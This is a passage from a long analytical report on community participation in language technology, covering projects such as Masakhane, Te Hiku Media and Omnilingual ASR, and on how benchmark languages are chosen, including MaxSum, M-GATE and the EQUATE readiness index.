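The comparison with colonialism fits some of these habits better than others. A researcher who ignores an existing dictionary is mostly wasting effort. Taking recordings that a community regards as its own and deciding alone what to do with them is much closer to what colonial governments did.

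Bird proposes that researchers begin by spending time with a community and finding out what its members already want to do with their language. The community would keep authority over its recordings. Researchers would judge a project by how much of the money reached Indigenous participants, whether those participants received a working product and could maintain it, and what they thought of it. He also suggests improving technology for the languages people use with outsiders. Someone who speaks a local language at home and Aboriginal English at the clinic may gain more from software that understands Aboriginal English.

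### What people in Arnhem Land wanted

Bird learned much of this from a failed attempt to record speech in Arnhem Land, in the far north of Australia. *Centering the Speech Community* (Bird and Yibarbuk, 2024) describes his work there with Dean Yibarbuk, a senior elder who speaks 16 languages. Bird arrived in 2016 planning to collect a million words of transcribed speech in Kunwinjku, which has about 2,000 speakers, and to build the usual tools. People agreed to record stories but did not turn up, or politely changed the subject.

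Bird made more progress once he started helping at a local school and with the rangers who manage the land. Over three years, the collaborators ran six two-week workshops, at which his students demonstrated prototypes. Participants soon tired of transcribing but liked discussing words and their cultural significance. People kept asking for help in passing on knowledge to children, young rangers and newcomers. Nobody expressed a need for machine translation.

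The resulting tools were very simple, and they helped a person learn a language, whereas in most language technology people help a machine learn. People in Arnhem Land address each other by kinship terms, and calling out someone's name is rude. Bird first built an app that stored the right term with a portrait of each new acquaintance, but asking for a portrait felt too uncomfortable. It took him another year to realise that a selfie of both people would work, since people already took selfies and a kinship term describes how two people are related. He also made 10-to-15-second recordings of phrases on his phone as they came up at work, and learned vocabulary by replaying guided tours of the settlement.

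The failed collection is good evidence that an experienced researcher misjudged what people would give their time to. The evidence that the tools benefited Kunwinjku speakers is weaker, because the main user was Bird. Yibarbuk reports that people were happy to see him learning and took it as a sign of respect, but no one compared newcomers who used the tools with those who did not. The lack of interest in translation is also hard to interpret, because people there already use Aboriginal English with outsiders, and few people ask for a tool they have never seen work in their own language.

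Other Australian studies also found a gap between what speakers and experts wanted. In a 2014 survey that Bird cites without giving its size, most people were less interested in becoming proficient than in strengthening their connection with their language and culture. In a 2010 study, Bedford and Casson arranged language activities by how much control they left to the community. Communities wanted support for activities at one end of the range, while linguists and national funding programmes favoured those at the other.

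These answers do not apply to every language. Bush and colleagues found that most of the students they studied in Curaçao and Aruba wanted to use AI in English. In Africa, hundreds of people volunteered to build a language technology that nobody in Arnhem Land had asked for.

### Five degrees of involvement

Researchers call very different arrangements "participatory". *COACT*, a roadmap by Petti, Claus and colleagues for building language AI with communities, ranks them on a ladder. The bottom rungs are forms of manipulation. On the middle rungs, people receive information or give opinions, and on the top rungs they share or hold control. *COACT* cites research showing that most participatory AI projects go no further than informing and consulting people.

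For language technology, it helps to ask which of these things speakers do:

- **Supply data.** They record, write or label material.
- **Check output.** They judge or correct what a system produces.
- **Set the task.** They decide what to build, and for which language.
- **Own the result.** They control the data and the system, and any income from them.
- **Refuse.** They can withhold material or stop a project.

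Speakers can have some of these powers without the others. For example, a community could own a system trained on old radio programmes without making any new recordings. One person's refusal to record has less effect than a group's, because a company can hire a neighbour instead.

### Masakhane: volunteers who chose their own languages

Masakhane is an online research community for African languages that began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning school. Its founding paper, *Masakhane* (2020), lists its authors in random order after the symbol ∀ ("for all"), which stands for the whole community. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) reports that the community grew to more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries within a year.

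Anyone could join, whatever their training. Members met online every week and voted on the agenda. Tutorials showed beginners how to train a translation model on Google's online computing service, so they did not need powerful computers of their own. A member who joined to translate teaching materials could learn to build the translation model themselves.

Within that first year, 33 participants contributed 46 translation benchmarks, most of them for translating from English into 39 African languages. The participants chose the languages they valued most, including many with little available data. Sixteen of the target languages were in the lowest of Joshi and colleagues' six data classes, and 11 were in the next one up.

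Members also created new data. Nigerian participants translated their own writing, including religious stories and undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. A translator in South Africa's parliament helped the group get texts that were officially public but hard to obtain. An outside engineer would probably not have found any of this material.

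The clearest scientific benefit came from checking the models' translations. Most of the models were trained on a collection of missionary texts, and the standard test used sentences from the same collection. In ten days, eleven volunteers, often with help from family and friends, corrected 707 translations of sentences from a COVID-19 survey and TED talks. The table gives BLEU scores for five of the nine languages.

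| Language | Training examples | Standard test (religious text) | COVID-19 survey, against corrections | TED talks, against corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.3 | – | 7.9 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.9 | – | 60.5 |

The last two columns compare each translation with a corrected version of itself. People who correct a sentence usually keep whatever they can, so these scores should be higher than scores against an independent translation. The results for Pidgin and Luo are therefore even worse than they look. On the standard test, the Luo translations scored about as well as the Igbo ones, but a Luo speaker had to rewrite nearly everything.

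The gap between Igbo and Yoruba is less certain. Nekoto and colleagues attribute it to Igbo's many dialects, which the model mixed, while the evaluator had to settle on one. A lenient Yoruba evaluator could also produce a similar gap. Only Hausa had a second evaluation, and the two evaluators' scores correlated at just 0.56.

Masakhane's members set the task, supplied data and checked output. They published the models and code for anyone to use, so they did not keep control of the result. They chose the languages themselves but still faced a shortage of data, since the main source for most of the languages was text that missionaries had produced for their own purposes.

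Some Masakhane members went on to larger projects. Vukosi Marivate is the first author of a 2025 paper on African Next Voices, which aims to collect tens of thousands of hours of speech in up to 20 African languages. Chris Emezue is the first author of a 2025 paper on NaijaVoices, another speech dataset. Masakhane also became a model for others. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, based the advice to companies in its 2024 brief *Beyond English Centric AI* partly on conversations with Masakhane and its counterpart for Indigenous languages of the Americas.

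### Te Hiku Media: a broadcaster that kept its recordings

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, took a very different view of ownership. The broadcaster belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes), according to RNZ, the national public radio service, and its main purpose is to revive the Māori language. Outside developers wanted the set of transcribed recordings of Māori speakers that it had compiled.

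Markl, Hall-Lew and Lai (2024), in *Language Technologies as if People Mattered*, report that Te Hiku resisted requests to sell or license the recordings to non-Māori developers and instead trained its own system to transcribe its radio archive for Māori listeners. One employee recalled that people had beaten the language out of their grandparents, and said of the outside developers, "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service".

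Te Hiku built the transcription tool with Dragonfly Data Science, a local company, and then developed a synthetic Māori voice, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. In 2019, the government awarded it NZ$13 million for a larger platform called Papa Reo, as Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* reported. The money covers seven years from 2020. Papa Reo is meant to extend to New Zealand English and Pacific languages, and to let other small Indigenous communities create their own speech tools.

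Te Hiku's speech recogniser is 92% accurate, according to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an article from the chip company NVIDIA. That figure depends on the test recordings and on whether accuracy is measured by word or by letter, so it is little help in comparing the tool with others. People outside Te Hiku have found uses for the recogniser. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes a trial in the university's archive of Māori and Pacific sound. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, a page from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), describes Te Hiku's plan for a climate research platform that would analyse material in Māori and English.

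Under the terms of one project that RNZ describes, nobody may rebroadcast or reuse the recordings except in the ways already agreed, and the partners will review how well the tools handle dialect and names that are no longer in use. A public licence would give up control over rebroadcasting and reuse.

However, Te Hiku can withhold only its own recordings. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser released in 2022, on more than a thousand hours of Māori speech. Markl and colleagues think OpenAI probably did not use Te Hiku's data, but the company gave no detailed account of where the recordings came from. Anyone who can find enough Māori speech on the web can build a Māori system without asking permission.

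Withholding data may also disadvantage Māori speakers who use mainstream products. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, has complained that the big companies' tools still pronounce Māori badly (Scoop, 2024), and Te Hiku's recordings might have improved them. Jones also says that no proficient Māori speakers take part in making those tools, which he would presumably consider the larger problem.

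In November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig ran a workshop on what she calls the colonial grab for Indigenous data. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that Craig wants data to stay in Māori hands and sees it as a living treasure that people look after rather than own. On that view, "ownership" is not quite the right word for what Te Hiku has been protecting.

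### Omnilingual ASR: paid speakers in hundreds of languages

Meta's Omnilingual ASR, a family of speech recognisers, covers far more languages than either project. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) report in *Omnilingual ASR* that it transcribes more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recogniser had covered before. Much of the data already existed, but Meta also commissioned new recordings, aiming for ten hours of speech from ten native speakers in each of roughly 350 to 400 languages.

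Local organisations recruited and paid the speakers. Meta wrote more than 1,500 questions for them, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances. Speakers could skip any question or go off topic. One, for example, began by imagining life as a bird and then described how local birds nest.

Meta's quality rules resemble the habits that Bird criticises. They required transcripts to mark laughter and hesitation, and counted a crowing rooster in the background as a critical error. Even so, the corpus contains more spontaneous and noisy speech than most corpora.

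Speakers also caught errors that engineers could not have seen. Meta had speakers from a different contractor check a few recordings and transcripts for each of 206 languages. For 20 of the languages, they found material labelled as the wrong language. The samples were too small to estimate how common such errors are, but similar errors could easily go unnoticed in a dataset without this check.

Keren and colleagues trained models with and without the new recordings and compared the share of characters they got wrong. With the recordings, this error rate fell from 47.0% to 22.6% in the newly covered languages, and from 39.5% to 11.5% in 13 languages that already had some data. An error rate of 22.6% may be low enough for searching an archive by topic, but it's too high for a medical record.

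The table sets the three projects side by side.

| Power | Masakhane | Te Hiku Media | Omnilingual ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply data | Some members' own texts, mostly existing religious ones | Māori speakers | Paid speakers, partner projects and existing data |
| Check output | Volunteers correct translations | Te Hiku and its partners review the tools | Speakers check samples of the data; software scores the models |
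| Set the task | Members | Te Hiku | Meta |
| Own the result | Nobody exclusively, as it is public | Te Hiku | Nobody exclusively, as it is public |
| Refuse | Each member | Te Hiku, for its own recordings | Each speaker |

Keren and colleagues acknowledge that offering payment may put pressure on poor people to contribute, though they did not observe this, and that some communities may prefer to volunteer. They also warn that others could use the models for surveillance or unwanted moderation. A speaker who later objects to such a use can do little about it, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people may have downloaded.

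### Claims of benefit and the evidence behind them

In *Beyond Good Intentions*, Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla (2026) examined the abstracts and introductions of 100 papers on multilingual technology and low-resource languages. Serving a particular community was a stated goal in 55% of them, and reducing inequality more broadly was a stated goal in 48%.

Support for these goals was often weak. Seventy-six papers relied on earlier NLP papers, 28 on opinion, and 11 on a sense of threat, such as warnings that a language will disappear. Only nine drew on polls or on research from outside NLP. (A paper could count in more than one group.) Citing Joshi and colleagues can show that a language lacks data, but not that a new dataset will help its speakers.

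The study also found that 85% of the papers had an "explicit pathway to impact", which seems to contradict this. But to qualify, a paper only had to describe a concrete technical contribution and link it to a defined outcome. A paper that presented a Hausa dataset as a way to serve Hausa speakers could qualify without evidence that any of them had used it.

Ousidhoum and colleagues also compared ten of these papers with ten on the same tasks in English, Chinese or another well-resourced language. The multilingual and low-resource papers more often promised broad social results, such as disaster relief or less ethnic tension, even when they offered only a benchmark. Reviewers may be partly responsible, because they often expect researchers to justify work on other languages in ways they don't require for work on English.

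The percentages describe only this sample. The search terms included "revival" and "decolonization", which probably brought in more papers with social aims. Reading only abstracts and introductions could also mean missing evidence later in the papers. Most importantly, the study tested how researchers argue, so a badly supported claim of benefit can still be true.

The three projects have produced more than promises, but the evidence mostly shows use rather than benefit. Masakhane's corrected translations of a COVID-19 questionnaire were ready to be used to survey the public. Te Hiku's audience can read transcripts of its programmes. Health workers in Nigeria use Omnilingual ASR to transcribe Hausa in community clinics, "with the intention of improving documentation and patient care", as Keren and colleagues put it. Showing that patients benefited would require comparing records or treatment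 in these clinics with those in similar clinics without the software.

Participatory projects are also meant to help local people become researchers. In a voluntary survey of Masakhane's members, 86.5% of respondents said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. That percentage matches 32 of the 37 respondents mentioned in the founding paper. The community soon passed 400 members, and satisfied members were probably more likely to respond. More than ten participants had published their own work by late 2020.

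Ousidhoum and colleagues doubt that such projects usually launch careers. They examined NLP papers with very many authors, which are increasingly common, and found that people who first published on one almost never published again in the same archive. This is a fair warning to students offered co-authorship instead of pay. But the study gives no comparable figure for people who started on smaller papers, and those who first published in 2025 have had little time to publish again. Many of these large papers may also come from companies or other large collaborations with no participatory aims.

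### Who can speak for a community

A company that wants permission to use recordings in a language with 50,000 speakers might ask a council of elders, a language academy, a local university or the speakers it has already hired, and each might give a different answer. Bird acknowledges that every community has internal disagreements and that outsiders can side with a clan or a gatekeeper without realising it.

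Sharing a language with people does not make someone their representative. Ousidhoum and colleagues point out that speakers of the same language have very different experiences depending on their age, income, education and access to technology. A computer science student in Lagos may know little about what an elderly farmer wants from a phone. Yibarbuk knows Arnhem Land well, but he also chaired the boards of the school and the ranger organisation that Bird was supporting, so his view of what the community needed was partly that of its leadership.

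Consultation can leave out ordinary people. Petti and colleagues praise M-PESA, an African mobile payment service with 51 million customers, for starting with workshops in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, but those workshops brought together banks, microfinance organisations, charities, telecoms companies, regulators and technology suppliers. M-PESA's great success therefore mostly shows the value of consulting local institutions.

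One reply is to rely on organisations that answer to their members. Five iwi own Te Hiku, so it has a stronger claim than a company does to decide what happens to its recordings. This ownership does not give Te Hiku authority over every Māori speaker, many of whom live elsewhere, but it does not need that authority to control its own archive.

The reply works less well for decisions that affect a whole language. Releasing a recogniser for Kunwinjku would affect all 2,000 speakers, including those who never recorded anything, and there may be no body that can consent for all of them. Still, lacking a perfect representative is a poor reason to consult nobody. Six workshops were enough to show that Bird's original plan was wrong, though they could not establish what every speaker wanted.

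### Cost and scale

Bird spent years in Arnhem Land working on one language. Bird and Yibarbuk count about 5,200 oral languages that children still learn, and there are far too few researchers to do the same for each. Te Hiku's approach is expensive, as a grant the size of Papa Reo's for each of 1,000 languages would total NZ$13 billion. Meta reached hundreds of languages with a single set of questions because it did not ask each community what it wanted.

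Reviewers have often asked Bird and Yibarbuk how their findings would apply elsewhere. They reply that other researchers can use their method even where the tools themselves are unsuitable. In Ireland, for example, a researcher would first notice that Irish has two different groups of speakers. Some learn it at home in Irish-speaking districts, while others grow up with English and learn Irish later, often with more emphasis on writing. The two groups may well want different things from the same software. This reply is a good defence of the research, though it does not make the work quicker.

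Masakhane covered about 40 languages within a year, mostly with volunteers, which shows that participatory work can be fast and cheap, at least for some tasks. But the cost to funders is low partly because volunteers are unpaid, and unpaid work favours people with free time, a good internet connection and an interest in technology. Ousidhoum and colleagues warn that junior researchers may join such projects out of a sense of duty to their language and get neither adequate pay nor recognition.

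Bird's suggestion about languages of wider communication would also save money, since one recogniser that handled Aboriginal English well could serve people who speak dozens of languages at home. It would not help anyone who wants software in Kunwinjku, but there was little demand for that at the workshops.

Communities can also build on a company's work without handing over their recordings. Keren and colleagues took a small version of Omnilingual ASR and trained it further on 7.6 hours of Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives. The model's error rate fell from 19.2% to 5.5%, matching Meta's largest model, which is more than 20 times the size. The extra training takes about an hour on 32 graphics processors, and the adapted model can run on modest equipment. A broadcaster with a few hours of transcribed speech could do the same on rented computers and keep both the recordings and the adapted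 model. It would still depend on Meta for the original model, much as Te Hiku depends on NVIDIA for some of its software.

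## Choosing languages by statistics, by speakers' needs, or by both

Suppose a benchmark's developers have the resources to add ten more languages. They could use an algorithm to pick the ten that add most to the benchmark's grammatical range, or they could ask which communities want to be included and have people willing to do the work. The two methods would probably choose mostly different languages.

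### The case for each method

Statistical selection is reproducible, so anyone who runs MaxSum, which seeks the largest total grammatical distance between languages, on the same database and starting list gets the same languages. A developer who commits to such a rule in advance cannot quietly drop a language because a system fails in it.

Few benchmarks have had such a rule. Ploeger and colleagues examined how the developers of several well-known benchmarks chose languages. They found no explicit criteria for the translation benchmark FLORES-200 or for Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences labelled with their grammatical structure, because both projects mainly aimed to include as many languages as possible. TyDiQA's developers wanted diversity but described their languages' grammar only after choosing them. The developers of XCOPA, a test of everyday reasoning, set out to sample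 for variety but seem to have measured it only afterwards.

Selecting languages by a rule also exposes the bias of convenience samples. The usual test languages, for example, overstated the quality of Meta's translator by 14 BLEU points. Random selection also gives researchers a reason to generalise, because a system's average score on 30 languages drawn at random from a list estimates its average for the whole list. Researchers can infer little about a 31st language from 30 that volunteers happened to bring.

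An algorithm can also pick a language nobody is lobbying for. Communities that ask for technology tend to have universities, internet access and people who know what to ask for, so relying on requests has its own convenience bias. Even Masakhane's volunteers were people who could join weekly meetings online. Grammatical databases have gaps too, but Ploeger and colleagues argue that their coverage is much less skewed than the choice of languages in NLP research.

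The case for human-centred selection starts from the purpose of a test. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples that have nothing to do with grammar. The first is tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries. A health test translated from English into an Indian language may leave out what Indian users want to know about it. The second is a chatbot that gives reproductive health advice in Tagalog. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues would test it on that subject, with the social barriers in the Philippines in mind, as well as on Tagalog in general.

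Somebody also has to judge the answers. For Samiksha, a set of health tests for India, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project worked with community health workers, who knew which terms people use and how long they like answers to be. If an algorithm selects a language for which the developers know no such people, they may have to use another model to judge the answers. In their audit, Uppadhyay and colleagues found that only 8 of 51 benchmarks describe the annotators' backgrounds and only 17 disclose their pay.

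Speakers' consent matters as well, because creating test data takes their time and publishing it lets anyone use it for any purpose. MaxSum can select any language whose grammar linguists have described, regardless of what its speakers think.

Hardly anyone argues for choosing languages by statistics alone or by speakers' needs alone. Ploeger and colleagues call grammatical generality only a "fragment" of multilingual fairness and want language technology to be "a collaborative effort that involves speakers". Bhatia and colleagues argue for involving speakers, but they suggest organising civil-society groups either by region or by linguistic categories, such as tonal languages and those with complex word structure. The disagreement is about which consideration should come first, and for which decisions.

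### Tariana and Seri

Ploeger and colleagues applied their method to five benchmarks, using MaxSum to find the one language that would add most to each. Entropy measures how evenly grammatical features are split among the languages, and the last column gives the share of possible feature values that occur at least once.

| Benchmark | Languages | Matched to Grambank | Best addition | Entropy | Feature values included |
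|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 (translation) | 195 | 105 | Tariana | 0.717 → 0.721 | 98.8% → 98.8% |
| Universal Dependencies (sentence structure) | 158 | 80 | Tariana | 0.681 → 0.687 | 98.5% → 98.5% |
| TyDiQA (question answering) | 11 | 7 | Movima | 0.627 → 0.693 | 88.3% → 92.8% |
| XCOPA (everyday reasoning) | 11 | 7 | Tariana | 0.599 → 0.667 | 87.3% → 91.3% |
| Aya Evaluation Suite (open-ended writing) | 7 | 5 | Yele | 0.571 → 0.660 | 84.1% → 89.8% |

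FLORES-200 and Universal Dependencies, the two large benchmarks, would gain almost nothing from adding Tariana. They already include all of its recorded feature values, so it would only make some rare values slightly less rare. Adding a language would help the small benchmarks much more. In TyDiQA, about 49 of the 209 yes-or-no features have the same value in every matched language, and adding Movima, a language of Bolivia, would cut that number to about 30.

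Tariana is an Arawakan language spoken in a remote part of north-western Brazil. It is polysynthetic, so a single word can express what takes a whole sentence in English. Ploeger and colleagues point to cultural reasons for its unusual grammar. People in the area must marry someone who speaks a different language, so everyone is multilingual, but they strongly disapprove of mixing languages by borrowing words. Tariana has also developed features that its close relatives lack.

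Although the algorithm worked as intended, Ploeger and colleagues do not recommend adding Tariana to every dataset. They write that developers should also consider speakers' needs and the availability of data.

That seems right, and the burden on speakers is one reason. Tariana has perhaps a hundred speakers, and some of them would have to translate about 2,000 English sentences from sites like Wikinews to add it to FLORES-200. MaxSum also gives the same answer every time, so teams that start from similar lists of languages will keep finding the same few outliers. Tariana is already the best addition to three of the five benchmarks. Reproducibility is useful in a measurement, but here it would send one developer after another to the same small community. A random draw would spread the requests more widely.

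The benefit to speakers is also uncertain. People who grow up with several languages may have little use for software in Tariana, or they may want it very much for their children, and measures of grammatical distance cannot show which is true.

Ploeger and colleagues suggest narrowing the sampling frame (the list of languages the algorithm chooses from) before running the algorithm. They demonstrate this with Universal Dependencies, whose website lists languages for which people have expressed interest in providing data but have not yet delivered valid data. Seventeen of these languages were in Grambank but not yet in Universal Dependencies. From these, MaxSum chose Seri, a language of north-western Mexico with no known relatives.

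Seri is a more practical choice than Tariana because somebody has offered to annotate it. Ploeger and colleagues present the narrower frame as a way to consider both speakers' needs and the availability of annotators, but the list shows only whether annotators are available. The person who offered could be a linguist in another country. Seri has under a thousand speakers, and a collection of sentences with their grammar marked would be useful mainly to linguists and software developers. The example shows how to combine the two methods, but it is still unknown whether Seri speakers want to be included.

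### Estimating performance and allocating investment

Developers sometimes choose languages to estimate how well a system works across many languages, and sometimes to decide which languages to improve. The best language to add for one purpose may therefore be one they should not add for the other.

When the purpose is to estimate performance across many languages, each tested language represents others. Danish can often replace Norwegian, and a language with 500 speakers can be as informative as one with 50 million. A fairly small sample is enough. Suppose a translator supports 200 languages and its scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The average over 30 randomly chosen languages would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it would usually fall within 5 points of the average for all 200.

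Investment works differently because improving a translator for one language usually does little for speakers of another. If a company improves it only in those 30 languages, speakers of the other 170 gain little, apart from some who speak close relatives. The company should therefore choose the 30 by need and demand rather than at random, asking how badly the system does in each language, how many people would use a better one, whether they want it, and what it would cost. The exponent τ in Blasi and colleagues' measure determines how much weight to give the number of speakers. Grammatical distance matters only if solving a problem in one language helps with others that share the relevant feature.

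Much of the disagreement between the two methods disappears once estimation and investment are treated as separate decisions. Human-centred selection suits investment, and statistical selection suits estimation, though a simple random sample often works better for that than MaxSum. Tariana might then be a good language to test but a poor one to fund, or the reverse if its speakers asked for help.

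Measurement and investment are not completely separate, however. Developers tend to improve what they measure, so adding a language to a leading benchmark is a small investment in it. Researchers also cannot ignore speakers if a statistical sample requires new data from them. Investment decisions, in turn, depend on estimates, because nobody can direct money to the worst-served languages without knowing which they are.

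Developers could keep one list of languages to test and another of languages whose technology they will improve. They would choose the test languages by a fixed rule, using existing data where possible and paying speakers for anything new. They would work with the communities concerned to choose the languages for the second list, using the test results as one source of information. Developers should also tell anyone who contributes to a test whether they plan to act on the results, because contributors may otherwise reasonably expect the test to lead to a better translator.

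Some tests in a language protect people who don't speak it. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers tests of whether models could help someone cause severe harm. It recommends using more languages than usual to test whether users can get round a model's safeguards, because an attacker can use any language, however few people ordinarily use it with the model. Demand from speakers is therefore a poor guide to which languages to test, though developers would still need speakers' help to write the tests.

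### What narrowing the frame costs

Restricting the choice to languages whose speakers agree has a price, which the Universal Dependencies example makes it possible to estimate.

| Addition to Universal Dependencies | Frame | Entropy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.681 | – |
| Seri | 17 languages with offers of data | 0.685 | 0.004 |
| Tariana | All well-described languages in Grambank | 0.687 | 0.006 |

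Narrowing the frame loses about a third of the possible gain, although rounding in the published figures means the true share could be anywhere from a sixth to a half. The absolute loss is trivial because one more language barely changes a collection this large. Adding Seri also raises the average distance slightly, from 0.725 to 0.728. A small benchmark could lose much more, since a single new language would make up one in eight of TyDiQA's matched languages. Developers of large benchmarks therefore have little statistical reason to ignore speakers' wishes, but developers of small ones face a real trade-off.

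The loss of diversity is probably not the main cost. Languages whose speakers agree to take part may differ from the rest in how well systems handle them, and this would bias the estimate. If a is the share of languages that take part, the average score is too high by

(1 − a) × (average score of those taking part − average score of the others)

Suppose that a system scores 70 in each of 100 languages with plenty of text and 30 in each of 100 with little, so the true average is 50. If speakers of 60 of the well-documented languages agree to take part, but speakers of only 20 of the others do, the 80 participating languages average 60 and the other 120 average about 43. The 10-point overstatement equals the share of languages left out, 0.6, times the gap between the two averages, 16.7. Testing all 80 participating languages instead of a sample of them would not reduce this overstatement.

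The bias can also go the other way. Te Hiku Media refused to hand over its Māori recordings even though it had the means to build good technology. A refusal like that could exclude a language in which systems do well.

Developers can correct for differences they know about. In the example, if they average the two groups separately and weight each by its share of the full list, they get the correct average, (70 + 30) ÷ 2 = 50. This works only if, among languages with similar amounts of text, agreeing to take part is unrelated to the score. It also can't make up for a missing kind of language, such as a polysynthetic one.

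A developer who narrows the frame should therefore report:

- how many languages the result is supposed to represent, and how many were in the frame before and after narrowing;
- how many dropped out because speakers refused, because nobody could judge the output, because of cost, or because nobody asked;
- the diversity of the best sample from each frame;
- how the remaining languages differ from the excluded ones in grammar, amount of text and number of speakers.

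The reasons for dropping out matter because researchers should respect a community's refusal but still have work to do on languages nobody has asked about. Almost all the languages that are neither in Universal Dependencies nor on the list of 17 are off the list only because no one has offered data, so it would be misleading to describe them as refusals. Where naming a community that refused could expose it to pressure, reporting only the number of refusals would be enough.

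### A settled written standard as a filter

Practical requirements can narrow the frame before anyone considers either grammar or consent. *M-GATE* describes its 30 languages as typologically diverse, and they do cover 14 families, plus Basque, and 13 writing systems. But its developers looked for that breadth only among languages that met six conditions:

- a widely accepted standard variety;
- an academy, government body or similar authority that sets the rules;
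- one settled spelling system and no unresolved dispute over scripts;
- no large gap between the written standard and speech that would make correctness depend on the setting;
- dialects that don't differ too much from the standard;
- broad agreement among educated native speakers on which sentences are grammatical.

These conditions have a good purpose. Besides translation, *M-GATE* includes a task in which models decide whether a sentence is grammatical, and the answer key can't be right if educated speakers disagree. But most of the world's languages have no academy, and many have no settled spelling, so the conditions exclude far more languages than a shortage of speakers or grammatical descriptions would.

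The benchmark's developers acknowledge that the conditions favour languages with institutional support, and that deciding which standards are settled is partly a political judgement. For example, they included Arabic, despite the wide gap between writing and speech, because Modern Standard Arabic has codified rules. They excluded Kurdish, whose two standards, Kurmanji and Sorani, have no common authority. Kurds have no state of their own, which is surely part of the reason. They also included Cusco-Collao Quechua and Guarani, which were borderline cases.

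The filter is also too broad, because it applies even to the round-trip translation task, where judges compare only English with English and no one needs a Kurdish answer key. The developers could have tested Kurmanji and Sorani separately, just as they tested one named variety of Quechua. Applying each condition only to the tasks that need it would add languages to the frame without lowering the quality of the answer key.

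### EQUATE: which languages are ready

Blasi and colleagues' global score can show where an improvement would do most good, but it leaves out how hard the improvement would be. Occhini and colleagues designed EQUATE, their index of readiness for language technology, partly to fill that gap. It combines 29 features of each language in three dimensions:

- **AI resources**, such as web text, speech recordings, keyboards and grammatical descriptions.
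- **Digital infrastructure**, such as internet access, household computers and connection speeds.
- **Socioeconomic conditions**, such as income, education, literacy and the distance to a university.

Each feature is put on a scale from 0 to 1, with a floor of 0.01. Within a dimension, the index takes a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the features instead of adding them. It then combines the three dimensions with equal weight:

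readiness = ∛(resources × infrastructure × socioeconomic conditions)

Finally, it lowers the score for each yes-or-no condition that a language doesn't meet, such as a national cybersecurity law.

Because the scores are multiplied, a high score in one dimension cannot fully make up for a low one in another. A language with 0.2 for resources and 0.6 for each of the others scores 0.42. One with 0.01 for resources and 0.8 for each of the others scores 0.19, although its ordinary average is higher (0.54 against 0.47). This makes sense for feasibility, because fast internet is little use to a developer who has no text or speech to work with.

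The weights within each dimension come from two surveys in which experts ranked features by importance. In one, 28 specialists in multilingual technology ranked the AI resources, and in the other, 20 specialists in how people use and adopt technology ranked the remaining features. Only five of the 28 and three of the 20 worked at institutions in Africa or Asia. The surveys did not include speaker communities, who could have quite different views of what makes a language ready.

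Occhini and colleagues find that more than a thousand languages that AI does not yet serve well have the foundations for language technology. Of these, 597 have fewer than three models or other tools. Most are in Africa and Asia. The researchers also single out languages like Moroccan Arabic, which have little digital text but whose speakers have the necessary infrastructure and living conditions. They suggest that developers have neglected some of these languages in favour of more prestigious standard varieties.

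The list of 597 is a useful starting point for a funder, but many of the indicators behind it describe a country or region, not the people who speak a language. The index gives a small Indigenous community in Australia Australia's figures for internet use, even if the community's own connection is poor. It fills in missing figures from other regions of the same country or from a country at a similar level of development.

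The score for AI resources also raises the problem of ownership, because it counts archives where linguists have deposited recordings of small languages. The people recorded may never have agreed to let anyone train software on their speech. A language can therefore look more ready because of material that its speakers would refuse to release.

Directing money to the readiest languages would favour communities that are already better off. This could be efficient, since the same sum would probably produce working tools in more languages. But it conflicts with giving priority to the worst served, who are often the least ready. A funder with that priority would instead treat a low readiness score as a sign that a community may need electricity, schools or recordings before a translation tool.

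Occhini and colleagues note that readiness measures whether developers could build technology for a language, not whether they should. A high score does not mean that a community wants the technology, and they argue that only direct engagement with speakers can establish whether it does. The index is therefore best used to decide which communities to approach first. If the first 20 say no, the funder should approach others instead of treating high scores as consent.

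### The New Delhi commitments

The choice of test languages became a matter of international policy in February 2026, when leading AI companies made two voluntary pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, at the India AI Impact Summit. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

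One pledge is to publish anonymised data on how people use AI. The other is "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". According to the Indian ministry responsible for it, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), companies and governments will work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for evaluation in under-represented languages and cultural contexts. They keep "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods.

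The ministry's description sets no minimum number of languages, gives no rule for choosing them, and does not mention asking speakers. A company could apparently comply by translating an English test into Hindi and Bengali, which already have far more tests than most languages. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls the two pledges "safety commitments", but the ministry describes them as providing more evidence about AI systems, not as ensuring any particular level of safety or quality.

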